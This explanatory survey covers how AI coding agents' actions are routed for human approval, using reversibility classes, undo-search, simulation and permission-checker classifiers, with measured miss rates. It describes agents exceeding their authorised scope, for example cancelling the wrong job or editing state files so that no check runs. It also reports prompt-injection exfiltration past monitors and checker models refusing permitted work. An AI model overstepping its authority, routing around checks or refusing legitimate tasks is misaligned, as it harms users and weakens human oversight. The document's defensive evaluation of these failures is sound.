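In *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a setting low-stakes when no small set of the AI's choices matters much. Only the AI's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

The formal version uses three quantities. The first, ρ, is the most that a single decision can change the expected value of the outcome, assuming that the AI behaves well from then on. The second, k, is the delay before the AI can learn from a decision, counted in further decisions. The third, T, is the total number of decisions. The goal is for the AI to fall short of a well-behaved one by no more than a constant multiple of

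ρ × k × √T

The product ρk is roughly the damage the AI can do before retraining corrects it. The limit on the total shortfall grows with the square root of T, the number of decisions, so quadrupling T halves the limit on the average shortfall per decision. The guarantee is useful only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake.

Christiano introduced the definition to separate the research problem of choosing a good training objective from that of preventing sudden catastrophes. It also works well as a test for a router. If a wrong invoice costs at most $50 and a firm would spot and fix a bad pattern within 200 invoices, the damage before correction is at most $10,000. If one invoice could trigger a $2 million payment, the setting is no longer low-stakes, however rare such invoices are. The same is true if nobody checks the invoices that skip review, because k then has no limit.

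A setting can meet the definition and still be unsafe. Christiano warns that if people can't understand what an AI is doing, things can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of them important alone.

### Sorting by type of tool

The easiest way to estimate the stakes is to use a fixed list of tools, such as Anthropic's list of safe tools for Claude Code. That list includes file reads, text searches, code navigation and updates to the agent's own to-do list. With a fixed list, every use of a tool gets the same rating.

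Matching the text of commands is more specific but easy to get wrong. A rule that requires approval for any command beginning with "git push" misses the same push written as "git -C my-folder push".

Tools can also come with labels. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, lets a developer mark a tool as read-only, destructive or "open-world", meaning that it deals with things outside a closed system. Under the protocol's specification, these hints are untrustworthy unless they come from a trusted source. The hints also omit much of what a router needs, such as how to undo an action, who is allowed to undo it and what that would cost.

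### Declaring what can be undone

Waghmare and Sufi's *Can You Undo It?* (November 2026) is a proposal to fill that gap. It defines five reversibility classes, each with a suggested policy.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changed | Act | Viewing changes that are ready to save in Git |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state, which no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify | Saving those changes as a new version |
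| R2, compensable | A known further step that gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Creating a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Clearing the list of changes ready to save |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone | Running a query that alters a database |

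R1 requires that someone has recorded the earlier state in full, that the agent's side already has the authority to restore it, and that nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. An audit log can provide the full record without giving the agent's side the authority to restore the earlier state. An email to a customer fails the third condition even if the sender can delete the stored copy.

A tool's class can depend on how the agent uses it. Previewing a file edit doesn't change the file, so a rule can give the preview a lower class than the edit. Each such rule has to describe a specific safe form, because a call can be unsafe without containing any dangerous words. A database query that starts with SELECT normally only reads, but it can call a function that changes something. The software assigns R4 to any call it doesn't recognise.

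A system can also lower the stakes before the agent acts. A database change is R4 by default, but it can become R1 if the system first saves the old values in a form that someone can restore. The system must confirm that the copy exists before it allows the change. This doesn't work for payments or disclosures, because a saved copy can't reverse them.

#### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft labels for 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They put 333 tools (62%) in R0 and 115 (21%) in R4. For 481 tools, they could compare the draft label with a class derived from the tool's own hints. The two differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. The hints gave a higher, more cautious class for 85 of these and a lower one for 33.

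Only some of the differences would change what a router does. If it required approval from R2 upward, its decision would change for 61 tools. Of these, 20 would need approval under the registry's labels but not under the hints, and the other 41 would need it only under the hints. Ten tools labeled irreversible in the registry had hints that placed them in R0. This doesn't show which source is right, because the registry's labels are unverified.

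Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. Of these ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so the match rate is a poor guide to the registry as a whole. The registry had placed 65 of the sampled tools in R0 or R1, the classes that don't require approval, but Sufi placed only 31 there. For R1 alone, the registry had 31 tools and Sufi had two.

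Some of the disagreements were about what counts as an effect. If changing a calendar entry also sends colleagues a notification, one reviewer may think moving the entry back restores everything, while another may count the notification as a disclosure. A firm that adopts the classes needs to settle such questions first, or its reviewers will use the same labels to mean different things.

#### What the classes would have stopped

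To see how such a policy might work, Waghmare and Sufi applied it to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on two sets of test tasks. In 949 runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent might read. The attack succeeded in 47 of those runs, and the researchers could link 29 of the successes to a particular action.

| Policy | Linked attack actions stopped | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
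|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Ask about anything that writes | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes with a session guard | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The session guard tracks what has happened so far. Once the agent has read data, the guard treats any call that could send data out as R4 unless its destination is on an approved list. The guard stopped 11 additional attacks, all because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since an agent can hide data in the address it requests. Counting web visits as ordinary reading brought the result back down to 18 of 29.

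Flagging those 11 attacks is worth nine extra requests, but the total number of requests is high. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had completed its task, only 119 would have finished without a request for approval. The replay also can't show whether people would have refused the attacks, because nobody answered the requests.

#### Undoing an action can cause harm

An action can also become harder to undo over time. In tests with text files, Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit one paragraph and then had another writer edit a different one. In all four versions of the test, restoring the saved copy removed the agent's change but also erased the other writer's work. A method that compared and merged versions of the file kept the later work, but it had to stop when both edits were on the same line.

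The same problem occurred in a database. The agent created a table, and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table then returned the database to exactly its earlier state but destroyed the new row. This would have passed as a perfect recovery in a check that only compared the database before and after. An estimate of reversibility therefore needs a time limit, or a condition such as "until somebody else changes the file".

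### Searching for a way back

Declared classes require someone to judge each tool in advance. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a program to look for a way to undo the particular action an agent proposes. People still write down how the tools relate, for example that cancelling a booking makes up for creating one. The program checks those relations against the current state of the system and tries to build a sequence of steps that would undo the action.

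Each step back receives a score from 0 to 1. An exact inverse gets the full value of *w*, the author's confidence in the relation. An inverse that works only under some condition, such as within a time limit, gets *w* if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A step that only compensates gets *w* × (1 − loss). An action that uses something up for good or has an effect outside the system gets 0. The score for the sequence is that of its weakest step:

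score = min(score of step 1, score of step 2, …)

Suppose an agent plans two actions. The first has an exact inverse, with *w* = 0.99. The second is a booking that it can cancel for a fee, with *w* = 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, so it scores 0.855. The plan's score is the minimum of its actions' scores, so it is also 0.855, above POLAR's threshold of 0.80. If the agent adds an action that can't be undone, the plan scores 0 and POLAR blocks it. Because POLAR uses the minimum, adding harmless steps can't raise the score of a plan that contains an irreversible one.

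Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Task scores improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest did worse. Five of the six models did worse on the shop tasks.

A router that uses reversibility as a substitute for stakes can block low-stakes requests. In the shop results, POLAR often blocked returns of delivered goods because a return has effects outside the system that nobody can undo. But a customer who asks to return a pair of shoes wants those effects, and a mistake would do little harm, so blocking the request protects no one. Sending it to a person would do less damage than refusing it, though POLAR's records don't allow a reliable comparison of the two policies.

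It is also unclear whether the search itself helped. In a separate set of airline runs with one model, the full system raised the score by 0.080. Because the airline tasks had no exact inverses, a version restricted to them blocked nearly every change, and it raised the score by 0.087. The improvement may therefore come from stopping a weak agent from changing things. Task scores also don't measure prevented harm, so the experiment can't establish that POLAR made the agents safer.

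### Simulating how far the damage spreads

When a system is well mapped, a router can estimate how far an action's effects will spread by trying the action on a copy. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardedAct, which does this for online applications made of many small services that depend on one another. When something breaks, a language model proposes repairs of five permitted kinds, such as restarting a service or restoring an earlier configuration. GuardedAct applies each repair to a simplified replica that replays recent traffic, then measures which services get slower or produce more errors.

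The reach of a repair, B, is a sum over every service within three links of the target:

B = Σ (service's share of traffic, from 0 to 1) × (fraction of the simulated time for which it is degraded)

If a service with a traffic weight of 1 is degraded 10% of the time and one with a weight of 0.5 is degraded 80% of the time, B is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. GuardedAct then combines B with a reversibility value, r, which is fixed for each kind of repair (and is unrelated to the r that stood for the cost of review):

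score = 1 − (B ÷ Bmax) × (1 − r)

Bmax is the largest reach among the repairs proposed for the current incident. A repair that scores at least 0.6 runs automatically, and the rest go to a person.

| Repair | r | Score at 10% of Bmax | Score at 50% | Score at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier configuration | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Limit the rate of requests | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
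| Shift traffic elsewhere | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Drain work from a service | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Restart a service | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

At half the maximum reach, restoring a configuration scores 0.95 and runs without review, while a restart scores 0.55 and waits for a person to review it. Both results seem reasonable. But at a tenth of the maximum, the restart scores 0.91 and also runs, although it is the hardest of the five actions to undo. Any action with r = 0.10 runs without review if its reach is below about 44% of the maximum.

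This may be acceptable for restarts, but the formula has no term for severity. If a firm extended it to deletions and an agent proposed deleting the only copy of one patient's medical history, the action would pass because very few services would slow down. Weighting services by traffic adds to the problem, because a backup store handles few requests until it is needed.

The comparison with Bmax creates another weakness. A restart with a reach of 2 scores 0.10 if it is the only proposal. If the model also proposes a repair with a reach of 20, the same restart scores 0.91 and runs, even though its effect on customers is identical. A fixed limit on reach, with a separate rule for irreversible actions, would avoid this.

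In 500 trials on a test application, Cai and colleagues found that GuardedAct restored the service 87% of the time and degraded 5% of previously unaffected services. A language model that acted directly restored the service 64% of the time and degraded 26% of unaffected services. Limiting the model to the five kinds of repair, without any simulation, cut the damage from 26% to 14%, more than half of the total reduction. GuardedAct sent 35% of its actions to people and added about eight seconds per action. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 lowered the rate of harm from 12% to below 2%, but raised the share of actions sent to people from 5% to 80%. These results cover five kinds of fault in one application, and the simulation can only follow dependencies that someone has recorded.

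### Small risks over many steps

All of these methods can pass an action because its risk is tiny. But an agent may take thousands of such actions. If each step has a chance *h* of being harmful, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is

1 − (1 − *h*)^T

The term (1 − *h*)^T is the chance that every step goes well. If *h*, the chance of harm at each step, is 1 in 10,000, the chance of any harm is about 1% over 100 steps, 9.5% over 1,000 and 63% over 10,000. When *h* is small, doubling the number of steps slightly less than doubles the risk. For example, going from 1,000 steps to 2,000 raises it from 9.5% to 18.1%. Nagaraj and Lee, who apply the formula to agents, mistakenly write that the risk more than doubles.

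To keep the chance of harm below 1% over 10,000 steps, *h* would have to be about one in a million. Even if reviewers saw every step and caught half of the harmful ones, the chance of harm over 10,000 steps would fall only from 63% to 39%.

Errors often share a cause, such as a misunderstood instruction. When they do, the chance of at least one harmful action is lower than the formula gives, but a session that goes wrong is likely to contain many harmful actions. If the errors are reversible, the total may still be manageable as long as someone repairs each one promptly, whereas irreversible losses accumulate.

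In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, reviewers blocked 90% of the harmful actions they examined, but they couldn't examine everything. Even with as much review as the model allowed, about 6.6 sessions in 10,000 ended in an irreversible catastrophe. At that rate, a firm with a million sessions a year would have about 660 catastrophes. The economists conclude that the firm should make such actions impossible, for example by giving the agent no way to send irrevocable payments. Their proof that nothing else can work assumes that review can't intercept the irreversible action. That assumption is too strong when a person must approve a payment before it is sent, though the person will still miss some harmful payments.

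### A step, a task or a whole session

A router that rates each step separately can miss small risks that add up, even if it rates every step correctly. Suppose a support agent may issue refunds of up to $100 without approval. After misreading a policy, it issues 400 refunds of $90. No single refund exceeds the limit, but the firm loses $36,000.

Rating the whole task at the start would catch some of these problems, but the facts that determine the stakes may not be known yet. Shang and colleagues give the example of a request to shut down a computer at midnight. In one version, the agent finds that the computer is running video-editing software, and in another, a monitor in an intensive-care unit. Because the request is the same in both, only a check made after that discovery could distinguish them.

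*Revisable by Design* (2026) proposes a reversibility ratio for a whole task. It also separates the agent's own memory, which a developer can always roll back, from changes in the outside world, which may be permanent. For example, resetting an agent to an earlier point in its conversation doesn't recall an email it sent. The ratio could mislead if it is simply the share of steps that someone can undo. A task with 99 harmless edits and one disclosure of customer data would then score 99%, whereas POLAR's weakest-step rule would give it 0.

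Some harms result only from a combination of actions in a session. Reading a confidential file changes nothing, and requesting a web page is usually harmless, but reading the file and then requesting a page can leak the file. This is why the session guard stopped attacks that a rule based on single actions let through.

A sensible router would therefore estimate the stakes at more than one level. It would check each step for effects that nobody can undo, update its estimate for the task when the agent discovers something new, and keep running totals of money spent, records changed and people contacted. The pre-approved budget for R2 actions is a simple version of this. In the refund example, a budget of $1,000 would have stopped the agent after 11 refunds.

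A limit on total harm should apply to whatever the agent can harm, such as an account, rather than to each session. With a per-session limit, an agent that restarts every hour gets a new limit each time, and ten agents working on the same accounts get ten limits. A single daily limit on refunds from the firm's account would cover every session and every agent.

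## Automatic permission checkers in coding agents

A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in an afternoon, and few developers want to judge how much is at stake in each one. Several products now use a *permission checker*, a model that approves or blocks an agent's proposed action in place of the user. The checker has to work out what the command would do and whether the user has permitted it, and published tests have found failures at both tasks.

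### One command through auto mode

In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told Claude Code to "cancel my job". The agent queried a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented auto mode at launch as a safer alternative to skipping permission checks. In that mode, the deletion would go through the same checks, in the same order, as the branch deletion described earlier.

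The deletion doesn't match any of the user's rules. Even a broad rule, such as permission to run any Python script, wouldn't have allowed it, because auto mode suspends such rules, since a script can do almost anything. The deletion is neither a read-only action nor an edit inside the project, so it goes to the classifier. If the agent had instead cancelled the job by editing a file in the project folder, the edit would have gone ahead unchecked.

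The classifier's first stage, the quick filter, must answer yes or no without reasoning. If the filter flags the command, the model gets the same input again with a new final instruction to reason before deciding. This second check needs less computation because the input is repeated, so the model can reuse most of its earlier processing.

Most of the classifier's prompt is fixed, but an organisation can edit the lists of systems to trust, actions to block and exceptions to allow. The defaults in March 2026 included more than 20 block rules, covering actions such as destroying or leaking data, weakening security and changing shared systems. The job deletion should fail because the user never said which job to cancel, and the one the agent chose could belong to somebody else.

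A user's request can override some of these rules. Under Anthropic's current configuration guide, a "hard deny" rule, such as the one against leaking data, blocks an action whatever the user has said. A listed exception or a request that describes the exact action overrides other block rules. For example, a user who asks the agent to "force-push this branch" has permitted a force-push, which can overwrite the history on a shared server, but a user who asks it to "clean up the repo" has not. The approval normally covers one action.

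Users can also add limits during a conversation, for example by writing "don't push". The classifier looks for these limits there each time it checks an action. According to Anthropic, a limit can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message that set it, so users who want a guarantee need a deny rule in the settings.

### What the classifier reads

When the agent tries to cancel the job, the classifier receives the user's words, "cancel my job", and a command containing the job's identifier. It does not receive the cluster's list of jobs or the agent's reason for choosing that job.

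Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't sway it. An agent that has picked the wrong job may mistakenly write that the job certainly belongs to the user. Anthropic also withholds tool outputs, such as web pages and files, because an attacker could put instructions in them that the classifier might follow. A separate program scans tool outputs before the agent reads them and adds a warning to any that look suspicious.

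Anthropic also tested giving the classifier the agent's messages and the tool outputs. This made it worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but does more than the user would approve. Anthropic suspects that the longer transcript was harder to read and gave the agent's framing more influence. Giving the classifier only the tool calls, without the user's messages, produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

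The chosen input leaves out facts the classifier may need. If the user never named a job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's identifier in the cluster's list or made it up. Anthropic has since had the classifier also read CLAUDE.md, the file that holds the project's standing instructions. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself now checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

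When Claude gives part of a task to another agent, Claude's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything in it would look to the classifier like something the user had requested. The classifier therefore checks the instruction before the other agent starts, then each of that agent's actions, and finally the whole record of its work. If the final check finds a problem, Claude still gets the results, with a warning attached.

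After a block, Claude also receives an instruction not to try to get around it. A false alarm usually leads to one retry and doesn't interrupt anyone. After repeated blocks, Claude Code turns to the user, but some runs have no user present. Claude Code originally ended such a run when it reached the limit on blocks. In the current version, the blocked action doesn't run, but Claude keeps working.

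### What the second stage changes

The error rates given earlier for the filter alone and for the complete classifier date from March 2026. Anthropic also tested both on synthetic data leaks.

| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

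The reasoning stage examines only actions the filter flagged, so it can release an action but can't catch one the filter missed. Adding this stage can therefore only reduce false alarms and increase misses. These figures imply that it released about 95% of the safe actions the filter had flagged and 11% of the overeager ones.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how common dangerous actions are. In the earlier example, where ten in every 10,000 actions are dangerous, the reasoning stage is worthwhile if missing one more of them does less harm than roughly 780 false alarms. If only one in 10,000 is dangerous, the threshold is about 7,800 false alarms.

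The cautious filter is impractical on its own because each session has a limit of 20 blocks. A false alarm usually requires only a retry, but at a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, safe actions alone would use up the 20 blocks after about 235 checks, and the user would have to step in. At a rate of 0.4%, that would take about 5,000 checks.

The 17% figure is imprecise because it rests on about nine misses in 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 30%. The sample also excludes overreach that nobody noticed, because someone had to refuse or flag each action for it to be included.

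In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission for a force-push. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

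The classifier missed fewer attacks after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings, including whether a repository was public. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had inserted into records of real coding sessions. Among the attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

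### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox, an environment that limits what a command can reach. In its default mode, Codex can read files, edit files in certain folders and run local commands without network access. It has to ask for permission to do more. With Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, a second Codex agent answers these requests in place of the user.

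Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the result with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and had no review.
- 720 needed to leave it. Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven.
- After the seven denials, Codex found a safer way to continue four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

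A person was involved in three actions out of 10,000, compared with 720 if the user had answered every request. The sandbox allowed most of the actions without a request. These ratios depend on the work and on how the user has set up the sandbox. The sandbox limits the damage an unreviewed action can do, but it doesn't make the action correct. Codex can still delete the wrong file in a folder it has permission to edit.

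OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a reviewer that reads more than Anthropic's classifier does, including tool outputs and the messages Codex shows the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. If Codex tried to cancel the wrong job, this reviewer could see the owner's name in the cluster's job list. It could also read a mistaken explanation from Codex or text written by an attacker.

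Codex stops what it is doing after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but Auto-review also checks the retry and can deny it again if its policy does not allow users to override the denial.

In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It denied 99.3% of actions caused by planted instructions when they involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. With other categories included, such as deletions and data tampering, the rate was 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer allowed actions in these other categories mostly because it judged them not serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed.

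Auto-review also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. This implies a false-alarm rate of 0.9%, but only if the users were right to approve them all. If users approved requests without reading them, a checker that approved everything would also look accurate.

OpenAI says that Auto-review is not a security guarantee. It never examines what the agent does inside the sandbox, and a model that was hiding its intentions could write a request that looked harmless. Deliberate attacks have got past both companies' checkers. Auto-review also protects only users who leave it on. In July 2026, after reports that Codex had unexpectedly deleted files, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said that this happened most often when users had given Codex full access, without the sandbox or Auto-review (quoted in Willison, 2026).

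### Requests that leave the limits unstated

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is an independent test of auto mode on harder cases. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests that make the user's goal clear but leave the target, the reach or the level of risk uncertain. The requests cover four kinds of maintenance work, including cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The researchers checked 253 state-changing actions against the benchmark's reference answers.

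Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far, with a 95% range of 73.8% to 87.4%. One reason is that 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%) were edits inside the project folder and never reached the classifier. When the expected command for deleting old files wasn't available, agents often edited the files that recorded the system's state instead, which can have the same effect without going through the classifier. The miss rate on those tasks was 92.9%.

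The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did check. It blocked 29.7% of the risky ones (a miss rate of 70.3%) and 31.9% of the safe ones, so on these tasks its decisions contained almost no information about which actions were risky.

Checkers encounter many such cases because agents tend to guess when a request is unclear. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on 2,208 requests with varying amounts of detail, letting the agents act without asking for approval. In the runs where an agent acted, it affected the wrong target or went further than necessary 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the combination. Vague descriptions of the target caused most of the wrong choices. Agents were only slightly less likely to act when there were signs that a mistake would affect a shared or live system.

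### Why stronger models and more context did not fix it

Yang and colleagues then tested the permission checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code with AmPermBench's 128 requests. They counted a miss when a checker approved an action whose target was outside the *authorization scope*, the set of things the user has permitted the AI to change.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
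|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

These results can't be used to rank the checkers, because each one judged its own agent's actions. They also vary from run to run. When the researchers submitted the same 24 out-of-scope actions to Claude Code's checker twice more, it approved 10 and then 16 of them. But none of the three products blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones, which is consistent with the earlier result for auto mode.

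Switching the checker to a stronger model from the same company didn't reduce misses in Codex (77 to 82 of 84) or Qwen Code (25 to 26 of 35). Misses in Claude Code fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, had refused all 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code blocks an action if its checker gives no verdict. Claude Code's false alarms on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

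Yang and colleagues tested the effect of more context by giving nine models the same 143 out-of-scope actions and 84 permitted ones, using a procedure based on Qwen Code's checker. On average, the models missed 58% of the out-of-scope actions with the usual input, 62% with tool outputs added, and 59% when they also received current details of each target, such as its owner. False alarms fell from 25% to 16%. The effect varied by model. With all the extra information, Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80% to 56%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%.

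The checkers lacked the rules needed to judge most of the out-of-scope actions, since 132 of the 143 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. The reference answer permits the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't say so. Even if a checker finds that a file belongs to a colleague, it can't determine whether the user meant to include it.

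No checker can enforce a rule that nobody has told it, so the 93% is not a fair measure of the checker's reasoning. But a user can lose files as easily when an agent breaks an unstated rule as when it breaks a stated one. A checker that doesn't know whose files the user meant could block the deletion so that the agent has to ask.

### Stating the scope

Yang and colleagues tested their explanation by adding one sentence to each request to state its limits. The sentence about the experiment files permitted the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belonged to the user and to a particular part of the software, but didn't list them. The checkers then judged the same recorded actions again.

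| Product | Misses before | Misses after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, whereas moving a threshold usually reduces one and increases the other. Only the drop in Codex's false alarms was small enough to plausibly be due to chance.

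Extra context became useful once the limits were explicit. Across the nine models, the scope statements alone reduced misses from 58% to 9%. Adding tool outputs lowered them to 2%, and adding the targets' details lowered them to 1%. The outputs mattered most for cancelling jobs, because the command contains only an identifier and the owner's name appears in an earlier list. When models had a scope statement, adding outputs reduced the share of wrong cancellations they missed from 60% to 4%.

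This may explain why Anthropic found that more context hurt. Anthropic added both the agent's messages and tool outputs, and its users often hadn't stated the limits of their requests. Its classifier would still have trouble with "cancel only my own jobs", because its input would include the rule but not who owned the job.

The scope statements improved the agents' behaviour even more than they improved the checkers'. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the statements included, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex, and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Qwen Code often got stuck on an unrelated problem with saving its notes.

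The gains would probably be smaller in practice, because the researchers derived the statements from the reference answers, which made each one complete and correct. A real user would have to think of the right limits in advance and might leave out the one that matters. In another experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, clarifying only the intended environment still left wrong targets in 40% to 49% of the runs that changed something. Teams can put lasting limits in a policy file, but someone has to keep it up to date.

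### When a small impact stands in for permission

The checker still approved some actions that it had identified as not permitted by the user. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user has authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the scope statements, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions low on authorization. It blocked all 46 of those that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk.

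In 15 of those 16 approvals, the reviewer mentioned in its stated reasons that the action was reversible, limited or small. These factors are relevant to the stakes, but they don't show that the user has agreed. If the agent cancels a colleague's job, the colleague loses the work in progress, even if the job is easy to restart. A router based on reversibility classes would make the same mistake unless it checked permission separately. The simplest fix is to block any action with a low authorization rating or send it to the user, whatever its risk rating.

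### Harm that the command does not show

A clear statement of scope doesn't help if the checker can't tell what a command will do. For example, "make clean" runs whatever instructions a file in the project lists under the name "clean". These may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They ran Anthropic's auto mode with other companies' models, so the results concern its design more than the product Anthropic's customers use. In this setup, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. On a different set of 682 tasks, in which the danger was more often visible, 14.8% did.

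The researchers' alternative, Caper, runs the command before deciding whether to allow it. It saves a copy of the agent's sandbox, cuts off network access, runs the command and records which files changed and which connections the command attempted. A model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. The changes stay if the model approves them; otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and sends the agent the reason for the block.

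Replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper, while keeping the same agent and judge model, reduced harm from 62.7% to 6.9% on the tasks with hidden damage and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the others. It also reduced false alarms on the safe twins from 3.9% to 2.0%. Observing a command's actual effects is important. In Wu and colleagues' own test system, a model that only predicted the effects allowed harm in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks but blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With observed effects, it allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the safe twins.

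A trial run works only for effects that stay inside the sandbox. Caper couldn't safely try cancelling a job on a shared cluster, because restoring the saved copy wouldn't bring the job back. A tool may also behave differently the next time it runs. If a user asks to delete some files without saying whose, a list of deleted files doesn't show whether the user meant those files.

### Leaving permission to the agent's own model

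Some agent systems have no separate checker for most actions, so the model doing the work also has to decide what it may do. Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SUDOBENCH*, tested ten models in this position with 135 pairs of office tasks. In one pair, a user asks the agent to follow a memo's instructions to email a client's contact list to a consultant. The memo comes from a verified colleague in one version and from an unverified outsider in the other, and the agent should send the list only in the first. It passes the pair only if it gets both versions right, so an agent that always acts or never acts scores zero.

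| What the system provides | Pairs passed | Unpermitted requests refused | Permitted requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the source of each document nor the user's permissions | 5.8% | 40% | 61% |
| Both | 49% | 86% | 63% |
| Both, plus a perfect block on unpermitted actions | 63% | 100% | 63% |

Without this information, the two versions of each pair look identical, so the 5.8% is luck. Adding it made the models much better at refusing, as the scope statements did for the checkers, but hardly changed how often they completed permitted tasks. A block can't fix that, because it only stops actions an agent attempts. The researchers examined 500 failures on permitted tasks. In 22% of them, the model refused because the material was sensitive, such as personnel data, even though the user had permission to use it. Other failures had more ordinary causes, such as running out of turns.

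SudoBench is therefore not a test of auto mode or Auto-review, where a second model judges each action. It does support keeping the two jobs separate. When a permission depends only on a list of what the user may do, ordinary software can enforce it without a model's judgment. Requests that come from documents are harder, because the software has to trace which document led to which action.

### Why the published miss rates differ

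The vendors report miss rates of 10% to 17% for overeager actions. Miss rates in the independent tests were 54% to 93%, but those tests measured something different.

| Test | Risky actions in the sample | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | Real actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later | 17% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April | Synthetic cases of overreach | 9.7% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | Actions beyond the reference answer, on deliberately ambiguous requests | 81% |
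| Yang and colleagues, November | Actions on targets outside the reference answer, on the same requests | 54%, 80% and 93% |
| Yang and colleagues, limits stated | The same actions | 8%, 20% and 20–26% |

The largest difference is how much of the rule the checker was given. A checker can recognize that posting confidential code on a public site is wrong whatever the user asked for, but it can recognize that deleting a colleague's old file is wrong only if it has been told that the user meant their own files. When Yang and colleagues supplied that information, the miss rates they measured came close to the vendors' figures.

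The tests also count different actions. The 81% includes edits that never reached the classifier, whereas Anthropic's 17% measures only the classifier. OpenAI's figure covers actions submitted to its reviewer and leaves out anything that goes wrong inside the sandbox. The products and their underlying models also changed between March and November.

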